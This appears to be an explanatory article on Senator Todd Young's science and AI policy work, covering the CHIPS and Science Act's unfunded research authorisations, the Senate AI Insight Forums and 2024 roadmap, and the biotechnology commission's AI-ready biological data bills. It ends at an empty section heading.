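# Todd Young's AI policy work and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

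## Who is Todd Young, and what are the CHIPS and Science Act and the biotechnology commission?

Todd Young is a Republican from Indiana who has sat in the US Senate since January 2017, after six years in the House of Representatives. He co-wrote the research half of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the law that paid for new semiconductor factories and authorised a large rise in federal research spending. In 2023 and 2024 he was one of four senators who led the chamber's work on artificial intelligence. Since September 2024 he has chaired the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a bipartisan body that advises Congress.

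Young sits on two committees relevant to this work. The Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee oversees the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research outside medicine. The Select Committee on Intelligence hears classified evidence about foreign powers. Young was a Marine intelligence officer before he entered politics. In 2007 he founded a group that campaigned against irresponsible government spending, but he has since spent years asking fellow conservatives to increase research funding.

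Young became interested in semiconductors more or less by accident. In a July 2024 interview, ChinaTalk's *Sen. Young on Tech Legislation (AI, Chips, Chevron, Civil Service)*, he recalled hearing about America's weakness in chip production from national security officials at social gatherings, and then in a classified briefing. Nobody in government could give him a rigorous comparison with other countries. He and Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado, later wrote a bill to create an Office of Global Competition Analysis that would make such comparisons routinely.

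### From the Endless Frontier Act to CHIPS and Science

The research half of the law began as a plan for high-technology research that Keith Krach, an under secretary of state in the first Trump administration, took to Young and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, in October 2019. The two senators introduced it in May 2020 as the Endless Frontier Act, with Ro Khanna (a Democrat) and Mike Gallagher (a Republican) as partners in the House. The name refers to *Science, The Endless Frontier*, Vannevar Bush's 1945 report to the president. The bill's main proposal was a new technology directorate inside NSF, with $100 billion over five years, but the bill died in committee.

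Schumer and Young tried again in April 2021. Their bill grew into the US Innovation and Competition Act, which added a separate plan for chip subsidies by Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner and passed the Senate 68–32 that June. The directorate's share shrank so much in the process that ChinaTalk called it "a rounding error". The House passed its own version in February 2022, and the compromise between the two became the CHIPS and Science Act. The Senate passed it 64–33 on 27 July 2022, with 17 Republicans voting for it. The House followed 243–187 the next day, with only 24 Republicans voting for it and 187 against. President Biden signed it on 9 August.

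Accounts of the act usually give its size as $280 billion, a figure that combines authorisations and appropriations. An authorisation is Congress's permission to spend up to a certain sum. An appropriation provides the money, and Congress has to pass one every year for most science agencies. The act itself appropriated about $52.7 billion for the chip industry, of which $39 billion was for manufacturing subsidies and most of the rest for chip research and training. It also gave chip makers a 25% tax credit, worth roughly $24 billion. The science agencies received only authorisations. The act authorised about $174 billion for purposes other than chips and telecommunications, including $81 billion for NSF over five years, and left later Congresses to appropriate the money.

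Congress has mostly not provided the money that the act authorised. *The bold vision of the CHIPS and Science Act* (Brookings, 2023) reports that NSF received $9.9 billion for fiscal year 2023, 17% less than the authorised $11.9 billion. A programme of regional technology hubs, authorised at $10 billion over five years, had $500 million. The next year NSF's budget fell by 8%. In February 2025 a group of national security leaders, in a letter on the website of the Association of American Universities (2025), asked for the $16 billion that the act had authorised for that fiscal year. Congress provided $8.75 billion for fiscal year 2026, a little over half that amount.

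According to *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder 2026), this is part of a longer pattern. Congress has authorised a doubling of NSF's budget four times in twenty years, yet after inflation the 2026 budget is within a fraction of a percent of the 2006 budget. Widder, who has spent a career making the case for the agency, criticises the authorisations themselves because each one wrote new duties into law that NSF must carry out whether or not the money follows. If that is right, the science half of Young's act did some harm as well as too little good, since it left the agency with more to do on a smaller budget.

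### Research as a security investment

Young thinks the science half of the act could matter more in the long run than the chip half. He explained why at a summit held by the venture capital firm a16z after the Senate's AI forums. Members of Congress, he said, do not normally regard an NSF grant as defence spending, because it is outside the Pentagon's budget. Yet the research contributes to hypersonic weapons, quantum computing, synthetic biology and autonomous systems, much as the chips are used in radar and nuclear weapons. He said voting for the act had given his colleagues some "institutional muscle memory" for the idea that civilian research is a security investment.

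The other part of the case was economic. Young and his allies had shown senators, state by state, how much the growth would be worth to their constituents. He said he would now make "the very same argument" for AI. He reckoned that half of the hard work was done because the authorisation was already law. The Senate's AI roadmap of May 2024, which set a spending target of $32 billion a year, would rely on the same reasoning.

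Given the later budgets, "half" looks like an overstatement. The state-by-state argument also works much better for factories than for laboratories. At the summit, Young cited the more than $200 billion of private capital that the act had drawn before the government had released even $1 billion. All of that came from the chip half, where companies could count on federal money and a senator could point to a building site. A larger NSF budget funds thousands of grants across the country, and their benefits appear years later and often somewhere else.

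By July 2024 the shortfall was clear, and Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked Young to explain it. Young blamed party politics. He said Democrats had backed the research money, while most Republicans had been sceptical and he was one of "a handful" in his party who spoke up for it. As the government's finances got worse, he said, members naturally looked for things to cut. He contrasted this with the Eisenhower years, when a surge of money for universities and national laboratories helped to win the space race. In the 1990s and 2000s, he said, the trend reversed and agencies could fund a smaller share of the proposals they received.

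He replied that fiscal conservatives should watch the ratio of debt to GDP, which a country can lower by raising GDP as well as by limiting debt: "Let's grow the denominator while we try and control the numerator as well." The arithmetic is sound, but borrowing for research lowers the ratio only if it raises output by a larger percentage than it raises the debt. With federal debt roughly equal to a year's output, each borrowed dollar has to raise annual output by about a dollar or more (somewhat less once the extra output yields taxes).

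So the argument depends on timing and on the rate of return, which Young described only as "off the charts". The government takes on the debt before the growth comes, so the ratio of debt to GDP rises before it falls. A member of Congress who has to defend this year's budget may therefore vote no even if they accept the whole argument.

Young also had a political pitch. He told Schneider that the idea had begun under Trump, so a second Trump administration could take the credit for reviving it. He made the pitch in print on 14 February 2025, weeks after the inauguration, in *A Tech Power Playbook for Trump 2.0* (Young, 2025), which called for a "systematic and sustained approach" to technology. Strain (2025), in *Todd Young's AI Playbook*, quotes the main proposals. Young wanted Congress to fully fund the science half of the 2022 act, and trade negotiators to make digital trade a core subject,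 building on the 2018 agreement with Mexico and Canada and the 2019 one with Japan. He also wanted the United States and its allies to build a common market for technology, with shared standards on privacy, safety and free speech and a high barrier against products from "countries of concern". Strain, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank on the right, admired the essay but disagreed with some of its "ideas and emphasis".

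A month later Young narrowed the case to research funding in *Funding for R&D isn't a gift to academia* (2025), an article he wrote with Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. *The Washington Post* published it on 24 March. Young and Pottinger argued that private investors prefer products that sell quickly, and that Beijing's subsidies make slower, more strategic fields even less attractive. They said federal money must fill that gap and lighter regulation must help the results reach the market. China's public research spending has grown 16-fold since 2000, they pointed out, though they acknowledged that the United States still spends more in total. The increase looks large partly because China started from a low base.

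By early 2026, Young was describing the playbook in football terms. At the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, he divided it into offence (investment at home), defence (export controls and hardened infrastructure) and "special teams" (alliances), the Indianapolis radio station WIBC reported.

The administration has instead sought to cut research funding. It proposed to cut NSF's budget by 57% for fiscal year 2026, which Congress refused in January 2026. In April the White House dismissed the entire National Science Board, which governs the agency. By Widder's account, the request for fiscal year 2027 would reduce the share of grant applications that NSF can fund from 19% to 7%, and would cut funding for the technology directorate that grew out of Young's original bill by 43%. House appropriators backed a 20% cut to NSF, while the Senate committee's draft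 of 12 November 2026 includes a modest increase, according to McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December. Even if the Senate prevails, NSF's funding will remain far below the level that the 2022 act authorised.

### The biotechnology commission

Congress created the NSCEB in section 1091 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2022, the annual defence law. The Congressional Research Service, in *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), describes it as an independent commission in the legislative branch. It studies the engineering of biology for medicine, farming and manufacturing, with tools such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Its formal task is to review how advances in biotechnology will shape the Defense Department's activities, a narrower task than its later output suggests.

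The statute provides for twelve commissioners, chosen by party leaders in both chambers and the heads of the two Armed Services Committees. Eleven now serve, according to NSCEB's *About the Commissioners*. Four are members of Congress, two from each chamber and two from each party: Young, Senator Alex Padilla, Representative Stephanie Bice and Khanna, Young's partner on the Endless Frontier Act. The other seven come from industry, universities, defence and intelligence. They include Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Michelle Rozo, the vice chair.

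Jim Inhofe, then the senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, appointed Young as an original member of the biotechnology commission in March 2022. The first chair, Jason Kelly of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, led the commission for about eighteen months and then returned to the company full time. On 12 September 2024 the commission announced that it had selected Young as chair (NSCEB, *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Selects Senator Todd Young as Chair*, 2024). This put a sitting senator in charge a few months before the commission had to turn its findings into requests to Congress.

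The original timetable gave the commission one year to deliver an interim report and two years to deliver a final one. It delivered them in December 2023 and April 2025. The original statute would have closed the commission eighteen months after the final report, in October 2026. Khanna's *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act* (2024) proposed closing it on 31 December 2026 instead, and NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* describes the commission's work as continuing "through 2026".

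The commission is advisory. It cannot pass laws or issue regulations, and neither Congress nor the president has to act on its recommendations. Its influence depends heavily on the four commissioners who also sit in Congress, because they can introduce its proposals as bills or as amendments to the defence law. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* records that Bice did this in 2026 with the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, which would create a federal office to coordinate biotechnology policy.

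Young has also used the commission to continue his older argument about research. In October 2025, at a Washington conference held by the chip company Nvidia, he said that federal research spending should double and complained that the administration had offered no vision. "They've disrupted. They pulled back on funding. If that's it, I'll be unsatisfied," he said, according to MeriTalk. He had asked his fellow commissioners to supply a vision. The same month, he told an audience that more money would require "being sensitive to … concerns about fiscal responsibility", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Congressional commission to deliver national biotechnology research recommendations*.

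The resulting paper, NSCEB's *The Future of Science* (2025), came out that November and reflects that caution. Much of it is about getting more from the money agencies already have. University scientists report spending over 40% of their time on administration, so the paper proposes a single application platform for all federal research grants and fewer progress reports. It also recommends that agencies stop expecting preliminary data, because that requirement favours established laboratories and safe projects. Each reviewer might get a "golden ticket" to fund a proposal that the rest of the panel had marked down. Private donors and companies would match federal funds. The paper's clearest call for new investment is for shared data systems and for autonomous laboratories, in which AI and robots design experiments, run them and adjust the next round with little human help.

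Commission staff wrote the paper with input from the commissioners, and its recommendations are not necessarily official positions, according to NSCEB's *New Analysis Since April 2025*. The paper defends basic research "driven by curiosity", with no commercial goal, but Young told the Nvidia audience that reviewers should give "some special dispensation" to grant applications in fields with an obvious security use, especially AI. Unless total funding grows, each grant that wins because of this preference displaces one that reviewers would otherwise have ranked higher.

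## What did Young and his colleagues do in the Senate AI forums and roadmap?

Young joined the Senate's main effort on AI in 2023. Schumer, by then majority leader, chose three senators to run it with him: Young, Mike Rounds (a Republican from South Dakota) and Martin Heinrich (a Democrat from New Mexico). In a speech that June (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*), Schumer explained why he wanted something other than the usual hearings. In a hearing, witnesses read statements and each senator gets five minutes for questions, often on unrelated points. Schumer thought AI would change before hearings produced a policy. He wanted developers, workers and sceptics to sit at one table and do "years of work in a matter of months".

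Young gave a more practical reason at the a16z summit. He said that hearings take place in front of cameras and that two or three hours of them seldom take a senator deep into a subject. The Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024), which came out of the process, gives a third reason, that AI does not fit within any one committee's jurisdiction. None of the four proposed to replace the committees, though. Schumer said in the same speech that the committees must remain the "key drivers" of AI policy, so the forums' results would go back to them.

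The group began with three briefings in the summer of 2023, ending with the first classified briefing on AI for all senators. It then held nine AI Insight Forums with more than 150 experts. The four senators moderated the forums and invited all their colleagues and relevant staff, but not the press or the public. In *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, Miller (2023) recorded who attended and interviewed many of the guests.

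| Date (2023) | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Inaugural forum | 22 |
| 24 October | Supporting US innovation in AI | 21 |
| 1 November | AI and the workforce | 15 |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as lending, hiring and health care | 16 |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
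| 6 December | Safeguarding against AI risks | 17 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 |

More than 65 senators came to the first forum, where the guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, but the senators could not ask questions. Far fewer came to later sessions. Apart from the hosts, Miller lists two senators at the forum on AI risks and five at the one on national security. But Mike Capps, who runs the AI company Howso and spoke at the seventh forum, saw about 80 Senate staff taking notes, according to *2023’s most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023).

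### Young's account and the guests' accounts

Young told the a16z audience that the forums spent "at least half of the time" on the benefits of AI, and that perhaps they should have spent more. He thought discussing the benefits was an important counterweight for the senators and staff in the room. He said the forums also helped "keep certain colleagues honest" when they might otherwise have moved quickly to regulate. His main lesson was that, after hearing the experts, senators of both parties accepted that they had to regulate but wanted "a light touch approach". He recommended waiting to see how the technology developed before trying to do everything at once.

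This is one host's recollection, given to an audience of technology investors. His interviewer, Martin Casado, is a partner at a16z and had been a guest at the forum on risks. The one-half figure is hard to check because the sessions were closed, but it seems too high. Only one forum had innovation as its subject. The national security session was mostly about adopting AI faster, and the second part of the session on high-impact uses covered opportunities. But the elections forum focused on threats to voters, and the forum on risks spent one hour on the dangers and another on how to reduce them.

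The "light touch" is Young's reading of his colleagues, and the guests' advice was more mixed. At the first forum, every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government had a role in regulating AI. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Miller that after that it was "a question of degree". Some guests wanted quite a lot of regulation. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University asked for a law against using opaque models for high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate model that people can understand is available. Damon Hewitt, who leads the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, wanted compulsory tests before and after deployment, similar to environmental impact assessments.

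Young and the guests largely agree about the tone of the meetings. In November 2023 Young said he was "frankly a little surprised" at how little the participants disagreed about government's role, though he expected labour questions to divide them later. Capps told Lazzaro that the senators were well informed and that he saw arguments only among the panellists. He thought closing the meetings to the public helped, because nobody was performing for television.

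Other guests were less satisfied. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, could not get back into the discussion to talk about bias in bank lending because the fourth forum gave sixteen people only two hours. At the forum on risks, Schumer asked everyone for their probability of an AI catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, noticed that those who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter, and he was surprised that the senators had invited them. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, was encouraged that senators were discussing the subject at all.

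### The contents of the roadmap

The four senators published their roadmap on 15 May 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) counted more than 80 recommendations in it, most addressed to Senate committees. In the Senate AI Working Group's press release, *Over The Past Year, Young, Schumer, Rounds, & Heinrich Reveal Bipartisan Roadmap*, Young emphasised American leadership and the benefits that would follow from it, while Heinrich emphasised guardrails, including protection for workers' jobs and for creative professionals.

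The senators' most specific recommendation was that Congress spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence "as soon as possible". They took the figure from the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Eric Schmidt and the former Pentagon official Robert Work chaired. The commission had proposed $8 billion for fiscal year 2024, $16 billion for 2025 and $32 billion for 2026 and every year after. To reach that level, the senators suggested emergency appropriations, which Congress can exempt from its usual spending limits. AIP noted that Schumer had already been a key architect of emergency funding for the chip industry in 2022.

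In July 2024 Young told ChinaTalk that the group had adopted the figure because "the best minds in the world", from Zuckerberg to Bill Gates to Pentagon officials, thought it made sense. He conceded that members still needed to know more precisely what the money would buy. According to the Senate AI Working Group, everyone at the second forum supported at least the commission's level of spending. But this support was not fully independent of the commission, so it adds little to the commission's original case. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, was a guest at that forum, and Schmidt himself attended two others.

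The Senate AI Working Group's spending list begins with a research programme across the civilian agencies, followed by the unfunded accounts of the CHIPS and Science Act. Among those accounts, the group listed NSF's technology directorate first, then the regional technology hubs and Energy Department programmes. Young had already pursued this research agenda, and AI was the new reason to fund it. The senators also asked for money for the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), which tests AI models at the standards agency NIST, and for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls. They wanted Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would make the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers, permanent in law.

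The senators took their firmest position on regulation in the area of privacy. They supported "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" that would limit the data companies collect, give consumers rights over it and cover data brokers. They asked committees only to consider whether developers, deployers and users needed new or clearer liability standards for harm caused by AI. They wanted a consistent approach to telling the public when a product uses AI, as long as it did not "inhibit innovation". They also held that existing consumer and civil rights law should apply to AI, and wrote that an opaque automated system may be unacceptable where a law requires a clear understanding of how it works.

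The recommendations for workers focused on training but also included easier immigration for skilled scientists and engineers. The senators also liked a bill that would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics track the jobs that automation destroys and creates. They asked for a policy framework in case general-purpose systems displace human workers on a large scale, but did not suggest what it should contain.

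In the section on AI risks, the senators first asked companies to test systems in detail and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards". This request had little force in 2024 because the industry had few agreed standards for dangerous capabilities. The senators separately asked committees to support the development of testing methods. They preferred rules based on what a system can do, which Congress could update as research advanced. Guests had proposed thresholds based on computing power or the number of model parameters, and the senators allowed for such proxies where tests could not yet measure capabilities directly. They left committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release.

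The senators took extreme possibilities seriously. They asked committees to decide when powerful AI systems should come under export controls, and when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does nuclear weapons data. They noted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, had no agreed definition. They asked committees to define it with experts, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and base policy on the result. These were sensible questions, but the working group had been set up partly to deal with problems that no single committee could handle, and after almost a year it sent nearly all of them back to the committees.

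### Criticism and replies

Many of the forums' guests were unhappy. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, collected more than twenty responses, and most of those from civil society were negative. Alondra Nelson, who led work on AI rights in the Biden White House, objected to the closed process and said compromise had whittled away any vision of a fairer future. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, called the forums "a stalling tactic" that had used up the momentum for regulation. They also warned that much of the $32 billion might go to the companies that own AI infrastructure. Venkatasubramanian told reporters he felt "betrayed", according to Lazzaro (2024), in *Senate AI group punts on regulation*.

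On 20 May a coalition including Accountable Tech and AI Now published a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). EPIC (2024), a privacy group that contributed to it, counted 52 other organisations and advocates behind the release. The report gathers research and proposals from civil society and universities, and covers issues the senators had largely passed over, according to Tech Policy Press' *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy*. The coalition argued that a process with "industry in the driver's seat" would fail the public and could make AI's existing harms worse, Axios (2024) reported. It wanted future efforts to start with civil society and to give real power to people who represent affected communities.

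Schumer replied that civil rights groups, labour and critics of AI had all taken part (Michigan Public, 2024). The guest lists mostly support him on attendance. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, Miller classed 44 as industry, nearly 40 as civil society and 14 as academics. The balance was worse at the sessions that mattered most to technology companies. About 60% of the guests at the first forum were public figures from prominent technology firms, and only three of the 21 at the national security forum came from civil liberties groups or a union.

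The complaint about the results is harder to answer, because the spending proposals name agencies, accounts and bills, while in most of the proposed safeguards the senators ask a committee to "consider" or "explore" something. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, found the word "bias" three times in the document, including twice in the appendix. The senators published links to the guests' written statements but no transcripts, so outsiders cannot tell which arguments persuaded the senators.

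Schumer also defended the lack of rules by saying that AI was changing too quickly and "We didn't want to rush this." Lazzaro pointed out that the same senators were happy to rush the $32 billion. Young's defence is more consistent. He told ChinaTalk that the main task was to adapt existing laws on matters such as privacy and consumer protection, and that committees should handle any legislative fixes as usual. On that view, there is no reason to want a single large AI law. But this approach relies on committees that may never act, and Lazzaro noted that many AI bills had already stalled in committee.

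IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap, and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, who had been a guest at the forum on risks, welcomed it as a way to avoid Europe's strict regulation. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, criticised it for not mentioning an expert regulator but thought better-informed senators were a valuable result in themselves. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, objected to its ideas about export controls and nuclear-style secrecy because he considered the dangers behind them "overhyped".

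### What became of the recommendations

Congress did not provide the $32 billion. Under the AI commission's schedule, spending should have reached that level in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026. No emergency appropriation for AI research on that scale followed the roadmap, and NSF's entire budget for the year was little more than a quarter of that sum. Congress also did not meet the request on the CHIPS and Science accounts, and still funds those programmes far below the levels it authorised.

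The CREATE AI Act lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced it in the House that March. NSF had started a pilot of the research resource in January 2024, before the roadmap came out. The roadmap also recommended privacy legislation, but the main bill at the time, the American Privacy Rights Act, lapsed too, after a House committee cancelled a planned vote on it in June 2024.

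Congress did pass a law on one subject on the senators' list. They had supported considering legislation against distributing intimate images without consent, and President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. It makes publishing such images a crime, including those made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The roadmap had little obvious influence on the law. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who was not in the working group, wrote the bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar after a teenager in his state became the victim of AI-generated nude images.

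## How does the biotechnology commission tie AI to biology, and what has Young done with its advice?

Proteins carry out most of the functions of a living cell. Each one is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists learned to read the order of the amino acids long before they could predict the shape. An AI model can learn how the two are connected from examples. Its developers give it the amino acid order of a protein whose shape they already know, compare its prediction with that shape, and adjust the model to reduce the error. After enough examples, the model can predict shapes that nobody has measured. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaFold this way, and it predicts most protein structures to within about the width of an atom.

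Design tools work in the opposite direction. A scientist specifies a shape or function, the model generates sequences that might produce it, and a laboratory makes and tests the most promising ones. The results become new training data. Designing whole organisms is much harder. Humans have about 20,000 genes, most of their proteins do several jobs, and the same DNA behaves differently in hundreds of types of cell.

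The commission treats data as the bottleneck, and its final report uses AlphaFold to explain why. Scientists had spent decades filling the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive of protein structures, mostly one structure at a time. Every entry had to include quality measures and a detailed description, so DeepMind could train AlphaFold on the archive. Most other biological data is much messier because each laboratory labels and stores its results in its own way. The argument is good, but it relies heavily on one success. A protein's shape is fairly easy to define and record, but its function depends on the cell and the conditions around it. A common file format will not make badly matched experiments comparable.

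### From the AIxBio papers to the Senate roadmap

In January 2024, while Jason Kelly was still chair, the commission published four short papers on what it calls "AIxBio". They covered the basic technology, its benefits, its biosecurity risks and policy options. The benefits included new ways to produce medicines, food, energy and chemicals. In the last paper, *Policy Options for AIxBio*, the staff suggested a central office for biological data, dedicated computing power and a network of "cloud labs", where robots carry out experiments that scientists program remotely.

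The staff also proposed some oversight. AI developers and scientific journals could agree on when to publish the code of potentially harmful models. An independent group under NIST could assess the models, and the intelligence agencies could report each year on future threats. But the staff wanted the assessments to be quick. So that oversight would not give away an advantage, they also wanted a study of America's position against its rivals, and they pointed to Young and Bennet's bill for an Office of Global Competition Analysis as a way to get one.

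Young and his three colleagues put several of these ideas into the Senate's AI roadmap that May. They listed biotechnology among the sciences that a federal AI research programme should support. They asked for a government-wide effort to make data ready for AI, and for money to assess and reduce the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI might make worse. They also encouraged committees to consider the commission's recommendations, including those on keeping adversaries from getting what they would need for an AI-assisted bioweapons programme.

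The commission welcomed the roadmap on 20 May 2024. In NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Applauds Bipartisan … Roadmap* (2024), Kelly credited Young's leadership and said the two groups had been in contact throughout. The mutual praise is weak evidence that either group's ideas are sound, since Young belonged to both. The senators had also endorsed the commission's advice when most of it was still unwritten and the final report was eleven months away.

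### The final report and Young's case for it

In that report, published in April 2025, the commission says that China is "quickly ascending to biotechnology dominance" and that the United States must act within three years or risk never catching up. The commission made 49 recommendations, by the Congressional Research Service's count, and asked for at least $15 billion over five years. Its largest research proposal was a $5 billion programme to make biology "predictably engineerable", so that a designed cell would behave as planned, as a designed circuit does.

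Four of the recommendations concern data for AI. The Energy Department would build a "Web of Biological Data" to give researchers access to federal collections. NIST would define AI-ready biological data, the Interior Department would sequence the organisms on public lands, and NSF would set up the cloud labs. The commission proposed a demanding minimum definition of AI-ready data. Researchers would have to provide the raw data, all the experimental controls and a machine-readable description, in a form that others can combine with their own data, and make everything available through a software interface within a year of collecting the data. Before agencies required this for large federally funded datasets, NIST would test the definition for two years to check that it did not overburden laboratories.

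On misuse, the commission was most critical of the rules for DNA synthesis. Companies make DNA to order from a digital sequence, and screening means checking the sequence and the customer before shipping. In February 2025 the federal screening standards were still voluntary. The government had taken 13 years to update its guidance, and the new framework covered only federally funded research. Screening against lists of known dangerous organisms also works badly for new designs. The commission suggested a single body, probably in the Commerce Department, to enforce screening, license the highest-containment laboratories and fund better safety tools, including AI that can assess unfamiliar sequences. Scientists could report problems to this body without fear of blame.

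Young presented the report to a House subcommittee on 8 April. In *Testimony of Senator Todd Young* (2025), he compared biotechnology with semiconductors, saying that the United States had let China catch up in chip manufacturing and that the recovery under the CHIPS and Science Act "was not easy, or inexpensive". He wanted Congress to fund biotechnology before it had to pay for a similar recovery there, and to slow China down by protecting American data and inventions.

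Young explained the AI part of his argument to Galvin that summer in *There's a Real Urgency to Be Ready When That Bioconvergence Happens*. By "bioconvergence" he means the point when AI and biotechnology together produce decades of breakthroughs in a few years, which he also calls biology's "ChatGPT moment". If China gets there first, he said, it will be a "DeepSeek moment", after the Chinese company whose cheap AI model surprised American investors in early 2025. Young thinks winning this race would also make the technology safer, because companies with a large market share can set standards for its use. But the United States would first need safety standards to export, and his commission had just found that American rules on DNA synthesis were voluntary and out of date.

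### Biological data, from recommendation to bill

Suppose a chemist wants an enzyme that survives high temperatures. She may find gene sequences in one database, the organisms' growing conditions in another, and measurements of the enzymes in a file attached to a journal article. Before she can train a model, she has to find and clean all this data and match it by hand. Under the commission's plan, agencies would produce data to NIST's standards and connect it to the Web of Biological Data, where she could download a combined set.

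In the summer of 2025 Young and Alex Padilla, the other senator on the commission, filed the plan as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Axios reported that they expected to introduce a separate bill after the August recess, but they did not introduce the Web of Biological Data Act until 11 June 2026. The bill would have the energy secretary choose a national laboratory to run the system. According to Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026), the laboratory would have two years to build a pilot with a few types of data and five years to complete the full system, with common quality standards and mature cybersecurity. Young said the bill would keep existing privacy protections and secure the data against exploitation by the Chinese Communist Party.

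A second bill, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act, is based on the recommendation on NIST. The two bills partly depend on each other, because a portal is much less useful if its data does not match, and standards achieve little if researchers cannot find the data that meets them.

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, have endorsed both bills, according to NSCEB's August newsletter (NSCEB, 2026). Their support is informed, because DeepMind built AlphaFold on data that other people had collected. Both companies also have a financial interest in the bills, since more public data would save them a good deal of money.

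Congress has so far offered small sums and requests for studies. NSCEB noted that one defence bill's funding tables included two $5 million lines for AI-ready biological data. In reports on the 2027 spending bills, House appropriators encouraged the National Institutes of Health to study whether it could link its datasets, and encouraged the State Department to develop data-sharing agreements with allies. Young's bill has sponsors from both parties in both chambers, but it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

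### The other bills and the defence acts

The data bill was one of four Young was preparing in the summer of 2025. The others covered genomes on federal lands, biosecurity and cloud labs, and all four overlapped with President Trump's AI action plan. The table also includes the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, which Young and the other three members of Congress on the commission introduced that April.

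| Bill | What it would do | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| National Biotechnology Initiative Act (H.R. 2756, S. 1387) | Create a White House office to coordinate agencies, simplify regulation and publish a strategy every five years | Introduced April 2025; Bice offered it as an amendment to the 2027 defence bill |
| AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (H.R. 7907, S. 4069) | Set standards for biological data that AI developers can use | Introduced in both chambers |
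| Web of Biological Data Act (H.R. 9307, S. 4770) | Build a single entry point to biological data | Introduced June 2026 |
| America's Living Library Act (H.R. 7832, S. 4023) | Catalogue the genomes of organisms on federal lands | Introduced in both chambers |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | Act on the commission's biosecurity advice | Introduced in the Senate |
| Cloud LAB Act | Create a national network of cloud labs | Introduced in the Senate, summer 2025 |

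The White House office was the commission's first recommendation. According to NSCEB's *Congressional Commissioners Introduce Bill to Promote U.S. Biotechnology Innovation* (2025), its director would also be the president's principal adviser on biotechnology and would work out which agency handles which product. Young told Galvin that about 15 federal programmes or entities oversee biotechnology and that companies need one "air traffic controller". Maddox's *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House* (2026) reports that Young was still asking for a biotechnology leader with the president's ear in September 2026.

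The cloud labs have advanced furthest, and they have done so without Young's Cloud LAB Act. NSF announced up to $100 million for a network of labs in the same summer that Young introduced the bill, and a year later it announced $400 million. The commission can claim some credit for the idea, but the White House also wanted the labs.

Most of the commission's successes in Congress have come through the annual defence policy act. Young had hoped to get the first money through the act for fiscal year 2026, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Both chambers' versions included many of the recommendations, though Khanna said much of the rest fell to other committees, according to Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025). Trump signed the final act in December 2025. It restricts federal contracts involving certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers,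 as the commission had urged. It also requires the Pentagon to report on the security implications of biotechnology and propose improvements to its strategy, according to *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*, a summary by the Association of American Universities.

NSCEB counted 21 provisions in law that reflected its advice by 1 January 2026, and 26 by August. These totals include provisions that only partly follow a recommendation. For example, the commission had asked Congress to launch and fund a grand research challenge, but the strategy section calls for the Pentagon to assess whether one would be worthwhile.

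The 2027 defence bill could go further on AI. NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026) highlights a section that would require the Pentagon to develop a framework for evaluating and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models, and bar it from buying models inconsistent with that framework. This would give AI companies a commercial reason to meet the framework, but only if they want defence contracts. Another section would stop certain defence contractors from passing sensitive synthetic biology information to foreign entities of concern. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the full House had passed its version of the bill by mid-October, but the Senate's had passed only in committee.

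### The evidence on China

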